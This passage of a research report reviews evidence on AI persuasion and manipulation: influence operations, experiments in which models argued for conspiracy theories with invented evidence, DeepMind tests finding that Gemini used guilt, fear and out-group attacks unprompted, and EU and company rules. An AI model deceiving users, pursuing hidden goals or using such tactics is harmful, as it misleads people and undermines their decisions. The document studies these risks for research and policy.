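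That operation used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, explains that its fake research centre employed people in Latin America who did not know they were working for Russians, and that much of what it published was their own original research. The French company produced thousands of AI-written articles that almost no one read, while a campaign that relied largely on human writing spread much further. A lack of text does not seem to have held these operations back.

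These cases are not a representative sample. Companies report only the operations they detect and choose to disclose, and they often stop an operation before it can build an audience. A campaign that persuaded many people without being noticed would not appear in their reports. Claims of success by the operators themselves are also unreliable, since operators have superiors and clients to impress.

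The companies describe the operators, their methods and their reach, but they don't measure what the messages appealed to. Some examples clearly mix moral appeals with factual claims. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes comments, probably from China, that blamed data centres for raising average families' electricity bills. A reader can check the claim about prices, but the phrase "average families" also invites a judgement about fairness. Researchers could score a collection of such messages with a moral dictionary, as Kao and colleagues did with model-written attacks on press releases. To learn whether moral wording increased the messages' reach, they would also need similar messages without such wording.

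### How much influence to expect

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that models persuade well in experiments but calls this the easy part. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder, and changing an established view is harder still. The best evidence for this position is a field experiment that Velez and colleagues published nearly three months later. Their assistant moved opinion by about a point, even with eight weeks, an easy issue and users paid to keep talking.

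Stafford adds that people rarely hear only one side. Someone whom a chatbot persuades may soon hear the opposite argument, especially during an election campaign. Stafford also says that people will trust chatbots less after catching one in a lie. The experiments before the three elections could not test the effect of hearing both sides, because each participant talked with a chatbot that supported only one candidate.

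Others expect much more influence. Bailey and Torres predict that chatbots will become part of campaigns' basic infrastructure and help those with little money compete, in a country where campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online political advertising in the 2024 election cycle. Clark (2026) argues in *Import AI 462* that the contests with debaters and canvassers are a reason to start deciding now what to do with the technology. The strongest evidence for this view is the size of the effects once a conversation takes place, which were about 10 points among opponents in Canada and Poland and 12 points in the study that found so little effect from hidden persuasion.

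The two sides agree on most of the measurements. They disagree about how many people will have these conversations, and the evidence on that is changing. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation. Even small shares can amount to many conversations, because six leading chatbots had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025. If each user had one conversation a day and 0.5% of those conversations concerned elections, there would be about 600,000 election conversations daily. This is only a rough illustration, since it applies an American figure from one chatbot to users of several around the world.

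Some of these users are close to deciding how to vote. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* cites a *New York Times* report from July 2026 about voters who photographed their ballots and asked chatbots to help fill them out. It also finds that Americans ask Claude for more political information as elections approach, though they mostly want information rather than recommendations. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a ballot measure is already giving the topic the attention that campaigns struggle to buy. The 1-point result doesn't apply to this person, because most of the stealth group's conversations weren't about universal basic income.

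Velez and colleagues answer that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and that their views are the hardest to change. The small effects that the election experiments found in the United States partly support this. But a voter who cares a great deal about the presidency may know nothing about a measure on the same ballot, and the Massachusetts experiment suggests that a chatbot could have the most influence on such measures.

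So far the sceptics have the better evidence about hidden persuasion and about covert campaigns, most of which found few readers. Their case is weaker for conversations that voters start themselves, because no one has yet randomised what a chatbot tells such voters and measured how they then vote. Velez and colleagues point out that even a 1-point effect could matter in a close election. But their assistant argued against each person's existing view, supporting universal basic income with some people and opposing it with others. A company trying to win an election would push everyone the same way, and would gain little from those who already agreed.

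## False claims, manipulation and safeguards

The Zurich researchers' Reddit accounts used false identities, and the assistant in the eight-week experiment had hidden instructions to argue about basic income. Many people would call both manipulation, meaning influence that deceives people or bypasses their reasoning instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. Companies and lawmakers want to restrict manipulation without restricting ordinary persuasion. Moral appeals make this difficult because an appeal to guilt or disgust works on feelings, and so do many appeals that nobody objects to.

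### Drawing the line

The most widely used definition of manipulation in AI research comes from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), by a group based mainly at Google DeepMind. The paper calls a model's output rationally persuasive if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It calls output manipulative if it does this by misrepresenting information or exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making.

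On this view, manipulation wrongs people even when it leads them to a good decision, because it interferes with their ability to decide for themselves. El-Sayed and colleagues call this a process harm. An outcome harm comes from what the person then does. Honest persuasion can cause outcome harms too. For example, sound advice about diet may lead somebody to develop an eating disorder.

Moral reframing is fairly safe by this standard. El-Sayed and colleagues rank six persuasive mechanisms by their risk of process harm, with deception and tactics such as gaslighting near the top and personalisation at the bottom. Telling a hurried traveller that the train is fast, and an environmentally minded one that it is clean, gives each a real reason to take it. Personalisation becomes more dangerous when combined with other mechanisms, since it can show a persuader who is easiest to frighten. El-Sayed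 and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and shame a client's body in the same session.

A few months earlier, Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, had criticised definitions of this type. Defining manipulation as bypassing reason wrongly includes cases such as believing a credible witness, which people often do without deliberating, and misses peer pressure and charm, which can manipulate people whose reasoning is working normally. Defining it as hidden influence also misses cases, because people can be manipulated in ways they recognise. House buyers may know why the estate agent has been baking cookies, and a customer struggling to cancel a subscription can see what the company is doing. Klenk adds that if manipulation has to be hidden, the obvious remedy is to train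 people to spot it, which shifts the burden from the manipulator to the victim.

Klenk instead defines manipulation as a kind of indifference, in which a persuader chooses a method because it works and not in order to show the other person a reason. This definition covers software that tests several versions of a web page and keeps whichever sells most, even if nobody meant to trick the customers. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) also holds that a model can manipulate without intending to, although its definition is broad enough to include jokes and stories with plot twists.

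In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to pick whichever reply it predicted would persuade most, whether or not the reply gave the user a good reason. Those conversations would seem to be manipulative under Klenk's criterion of indifference, even if every claim in them was true. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, they would be rational persuasion as long as the facts were accurate and relevant.

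Philosophers do not agree on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most accounts by whether they define it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and describes serious problems with each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also calls the distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion contentious in practice.

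### Three appeals for the carbon tax

The definitions are easier to compare on particular cases. Suppose three campaigners write in favour of the carbon tax:

- Sincere appeal: a campaigner who believes that polluters should pay writes, "Whoever makes the mess should pay to clean it up."
- Borrowed value: a campaigner who cares only about emissions, and feels no disgust at pollution, tells conservatives to stop defiling the earth.
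- Invented harm: a campaigner writes that fumes from a local refinery killed eleven children last year, knowing that no child died.

The invented harm is manipulative on almost any account because it misrepresents information, and El-Sayed and colleagues list fabricated dangers as a form of fearmongering. The problem is the false claim, which a fact-checker could find. The appeal to care isn't at fault, because compassion would be the right response if the children had died.

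A sincere appeal is usually acceptable, even if it works mainly on feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Golden Rule appeals, which ask people to imagine being on the receiving end of their own actions, and says it is hard to believe that all of them are manipulative. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, says the same of Churchill's wartime speeches, calls for sympathy with the disadvantaged and government warnings about smoking.

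Even a sincere persuader may be manipulative. On some versions of the trickery account, a persuader manipulates people by giving them a faulty belief or an inappropriate emotion. A campaigner who sincerely believes that drivers are murderers might make a nurse feel terrible guilt about driving to work. For some philosophers, whether this is manipulation would depend on whether the campaigner considers the guilt appropriate, and for others, on whether it is appropriate. The encyclopedia suggests that inducing guilt may not be manipulative if the act is seriously immoral. A regulator applying that test would have to decide how wrong it is to drive to work, which is part of what the two sides are arguing about.

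Moral reframing often appeals to a value the persuader doesn't hold, and this is the hardest case. Noggle describes the political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for honest persuasion, under which persuaders offer only reasons they accept themselves and arouse only emotions they share, on the same grounds. A politician who fears that immigrants will vote for the other party, but talks to voters about crime, breaks these conditions. So does the campaigner who arouses disgust without feeling it. However, the conditions are meant to guarantee that an appeal that meets them isn't manipulative, so an appeal that fails them isn't necessarily manipulative.

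The philosopher John Rawls defended arguing from premises one doesn't hold, which he called reasoning from conjecture, but he required speakers to say openly that the premises are not their own. The legal scholar Micah Schwartzman develops the idea and answers the objection that it is insincere. A campaigner who doesn't believe nature is sacred can meet Rawls's requirement by writing "If you think nature is sacred, this tax protects it", which also gives the reader a reason to inspect. The same campaigner would violate it by writing "It sickens me to see our sacred earth defiled", because they would be lying about a feeling. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh also think the ethics depend on how such framing is used, since framing an argument around someone's values may make them more open to it or may bypass critical reflection.

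Every message needs some frame, but this alone doesn't justify a campaigner in choosing the most effective one. The encyclopedia makes a similar argument about nudges, using the example of a crowded subway carriage. Passengers inevitably bump into each other, but this doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door.

Dowding's conditions are hard to apply to a language model because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to share a value. Noggle raises a related problem about campaign advertisements, which may have dozens of authors with different beliefs. It seems more practical to ask what the company or campaign behind a model told it to do, and whether users knew. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) takes this approach, distinguishing open advocacy from the covert pursuit of a goal that the user hasn't agreed to and has no reason to suspect. By this test, secretly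 instructing a model to argue for basic income is manipulative even if everything the model says about basic income is true.

### Models that argue for conspiracy theories

A conspiracy theory is an accusation of secret wrongdoing, so promoting a false one resembles the appeal to an invented harm. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested how well models promote conspiracy theories in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against the theory, then asked for a new rating after a conversation of up to ten messages.

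Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned that some information might be inaccurate. The study had no control group because earlier experiments had found almost no change after an unrelated conversation. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the chosen theories as false.

The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. In the first two, the researchers gave it permission to invent evidence.

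| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Rise in belief when arguing for, in points | Fall in belief when arguing against, in points | False claims, for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% and 11.8% |
| Standard | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% and 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be truthful | 818 | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% and 4.0% |

When the model was free to lie, arguing for the truth gave it no clear advantage on average. The difference between arguing for and against the theory was 1.5 points in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second, and both differences could be due to chance. OpenAI's standard safeguards also made little difference, as the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them.

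In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The averages don't show this advantage for truth. Arguing for a theory persuaded many people that it might have some truth to it, while arguing against it led a smaller number to abandon it almost entirely.

Participants in the first two experiments rated the model that promoted conspiracy theories higher than the one that argued against them, both for the strength of its arguments and for telling them something new. A pooled analysis of all four experiments found the opposite. Costello and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, so it is unclear which model people prefer. Either way, participants in the first two experiments were poor at noticing when the model was deceiving them.

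In the fourth experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four newer models, which again had permission to invent evidence. The table shows the results for each model when it was told to argue for the conspiracy theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to | False claims | Change in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
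| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and openly refused in 15.6%, so belief fell even though the researchers had asked it to raise belief. The other three models mostly complied. When they argued against the theories, they lowered belief by 17.1 points (Claude), 18.5 (Grok) and 25.3 (Gemini), so neither direction was consistently more persuasive.

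Claude moved belief at least as much as Grok and Gemini did, while making about half their share of false claims. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this result fits the finding from the *Science* experiments that lies added little to the effect of making many claims. The newer models also wrote roughly 2,580 words per conversation, about twice GPT-4o's 1,250, which may help explain why they were more persuasive.

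People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Political views, religiosity and age were not reliably associated with the size of the change.

### Corrections and sharing

After the persuasive conversation, the researchers told participants in the conspiracy group that the AI might have lied to them. A new copy of GPT-4o then read the transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it ended 3.2 points below where it had started. One participant rated a theory about chemtrails at 49 before the first conversation, 99 after it and 10 after the correction.

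The conspiracy beliefs were therefore reversible, but the conditions were nearly ideal. The correction was immediate, followed a warning that the evidence might be made up, and came from a model that had access to exactly what the person had been told. Someone who encounters a deceptive chatbot outside a study may never get a correction, or may get one months later from a source they distrust.

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. Costello and colleagues calculated the percentage of people who would probably share a post for or against the theory.

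When the models argued against the theories, the share of people willing to post in favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against rose by 22.2 points. When Claude, Grok and Gemini argued for the theories, the share willing to post in favour rose by only 8.8, 8.5 and 4.1 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, arguing against a theory changed posts about three times as much as arguing for it, although the changes in belief were similar.

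Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, false beliefs may spread less from person to person than the changes in private belief imply. However, the posts were hypothetical, and a propagandist with fake accounts can post false claims without relying on converts to share them.

### Manipulative cues and their effects

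Costello and colleagues told models to deceive people. Google DeepMind tested whether a model also uses manipulative tactics when nobody tells it to, and whether those tactics work. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They randomly assigned participants to one of three groups:

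- Manipulation prompt: Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with particular manipulative tactics.
- Goal only: the model had a hidden goal, with instructions not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
- Cards: participants read one-sided arguments on cards and had no conversation.

The cards are a demanding comparison because they could also persuade people. The researchers measured whether people who already leaned toward the goal became surer (a strengthened belief) and whether people who leaned the other way changed sides (a reversed belief).

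| Topic | What participants decided | Model compared with cards | Manipulation prompt compared with goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Whether to support a national policy | Both versions strengthened and reversed more beliefs | No significant difference |
| Finance | How to divide money between a safe fund and a risky one | Both versions strengthened and reversed more beliefs | Strengthened more beliefs, but no clear difference in reversals |
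| Health | Which of two food supplements to prefer | The manipulation prompt reversed more beliefs; the goal-only version strengthened fewer | Reversed more beliefs |

Another language model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and attacks on an outside group. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies with the manipulation prompt and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal, so Gemini used some of these tactics without explicit instructions. Using them more than three times as often did not make it measurably more persuasive in these conversations.

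The results varied by cue. People were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations with appeals to guilt or fear, and more likely to in conversations with attacks on an outside group. These are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not adjust them for the number of tests. Gemini may also have appealed to fear when people were already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is.

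Results varied by country as well as by topic. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action on policy and health, even though their beliefs strengthened less. Most research on persuasive models has used British or American participants, so its findings may not apply elsewhere.

Counting manipulative cues has the same weakness as counting moral words. An appeal to guilt may be a trick or a fair reminder of an obligation, and both add to the count. Klenk makes this point with the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which could be a guilt trip or an ordinary complaint. Several of the eight cues also overlap with moral appeals, because guilt often accompanies care and fairness, and attacks on outsiders often invoke loyalty. A high count is a reason to look more closely at a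 model's replies, but it doesn't prove that the model manipulated anyone.

### Evidence for the safeguards

Telling a model to be accurate is the safeguard with the best experimental support. In Costello and colleagues' third experiment, this instruction cut GPT-4o's ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds and left its ability to argue against them almost unchanged, which is the effect most regulators would want.

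The instruction reduced the model's persuasive effect in two ways. In 14.8% of conversations, GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as that of the standard version. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the failures to comply, but their figures suggest that weaker arguments account for roughly 4 of the 7.3 points lost and failures to comply for roughly 3.

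This evidence comes from comparing separate experiments rather than randomly assigned groups, and participants' average age was 48 in the truthful version and 59 in the other two. The age difference probably doesn't explain the result, because arguing *against* the theories had a similar effect in all three experiments. The researchers also withdrew the permission to invent evidence when they added the instruction, so the instruction may have a smaller effect on an ordinary model without that permission.

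People can also mislead others with true statements, which philosophers call paltering. A model can list suspicious coincidences and leave out the context that explains them. In the first two experiments, even the quarter of conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points. Fact-checking each sentence will miss this kind of deception, because it depends on what the model leaves out.

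Refusals can also work, as they did with GPT-5.2, but they depend on the developer. GPT-4o, Claude, Grok and Gemini all had some safeguards and still promoted conspiracy theories in most conversations. Anyone who can retrain a model can remove its refusals. These models all date from early 2026 or before, and their successors may behave differently.

There is little evidence that disclosing that the speaker is an AI protects people from its arguments. Everyone in Costello and colleagues' experiments knew they were talking to an AI, and their beliefs still moved by 12 to 25 points in most conditions. AI labels on single messages made little difference in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, and Tomaino found that people argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI. Disclosure is still worth having because people may have a right to know what they are talking to, and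 because it would have exposed the Zurich accounts' false identities. But it doesn't reveal what the system is trying to make users believe. An experiment that randomised whether a chatbot disclosed its goal would be more informative about manipulation than another test of AI labels.

Limits on covert political use are the hardest to evaluate. Companies ban accounts that run influence operations, but nobody knows how many they miss or how quickly the operators return with another model. The field experiment on hidden arguments about basic income found an effect of only about a point, so a ban may prevent less persuasion than people expect. Part of the case for a ban is that users never agreed to be influenced, even weakly.

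Developers could also use automated classifiers to detect manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues recommend exploring these, along with red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but warn that people can evade classifiers built from a few examples.

### The rules in late 2026

The European Union has the most detailed law. Article 5 of its AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

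The last condition excludes much political persuasion. The story about the refinery deaths is deceptive and may lead a reader to support the carbon tax, but supporting a tax is hardly a significant harm to the reader. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) notes that many forms of manipulation and deception are legal, such as adultery or promising children a reward for eating their vegetables, and that a legal wrong requires proof of some further harm. Article 5 would apply much more clearly to a chatbot that talked people out of medical treatment.

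Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets out disclosure duties that start in August 2026. Developers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A campaign whose staff approve every article could therefore probably publish without a label. Article 50 also doesn't require a chatbot to disclose which side it argues for.

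The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. It lists four risks that developers should always assess for the most advanced models: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The manipulation it covers is the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta declined. Akbulut and colleagues point out that both the Act and the code define manipulation mainly by its outcomes, whereas their own evaluation also measures the process.

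The main laboratories' policies differ:

- Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, as a capability that could require extra safeguards if it made severe, large-scale harm possible. It used the methods of Akbulut and colleagues to test Gemini 3 Pro.
- OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and now deals with it through rules on how people may use its models. Its usage policies of October 2025 prohibit political campaigning and lobbying.
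- Anthropic has dealt with persuasion mainly through its usage policy. In September 2025 it replaced a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with narrower rules against deception, disruption of democratic processes and the targeting of voters.

### Legitimate advocacy

The difference between the OpenAI and Anthropic policies matters because the main objection to rules against persuasion is that they also restrict legitimate advocacy. A volunteer who asks a model to polish a leaflet about the carbon tax is campaigning, which OpenAI's rule appears to prohibit even if the leaflet is honest. Large campaigns can hire a writer instead, so a broad ban may harm groups with little money the most.

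Broad rules can also make companies withdraw from political advertising. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU in 2025 rather than comply with a new regulation on transparency and targeting. Honest and dishonest campaigns alike lost the ability to buy ads on those platforms, even though the regulation didn't ban political advertising.

A rule against emotional influence would be especially likely to block moral appeals. A classifier that blocked appeals to guilt and fear might block a famine charity's appeal, a warning about drunk driving and a speech against slavery. The people who set the rules would also have to decide which feelings are appropriate, and they would probably be more tolerant of appeals to values they share. Because the models in Kirgis's survey rated disloyalty more leniently than Americans did, a model used to screen moral language might treat appeals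 to loyalty differently from appeals to fairness.

Defenders of regulation can reply that a rule can prohibit invented evidence, false identities and hidden goals without mentioning emotion. Sincere appeals would remain legal, and so would appeals to values the campaigner doesn't share, as long as the campaigner doesn't pretend to share them. Costello and colleagues' results suggest that requiring accuracy can weaken false arguments without weakening accurate ones. The AI Act takes a similar approach, since its preamble says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

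The reply is convincing for clear falsehoods. It is weaker for disputed claims, because somebody has to decide what is accurate, and experts sometimes change their minds. It also does not address paltering, which means misleading people with true facts. A rule against paltering would require a company or regulator to judge whole arguments, including which facts a campaigner should have mentioned, and this would again create a serious risk to honest advocates.
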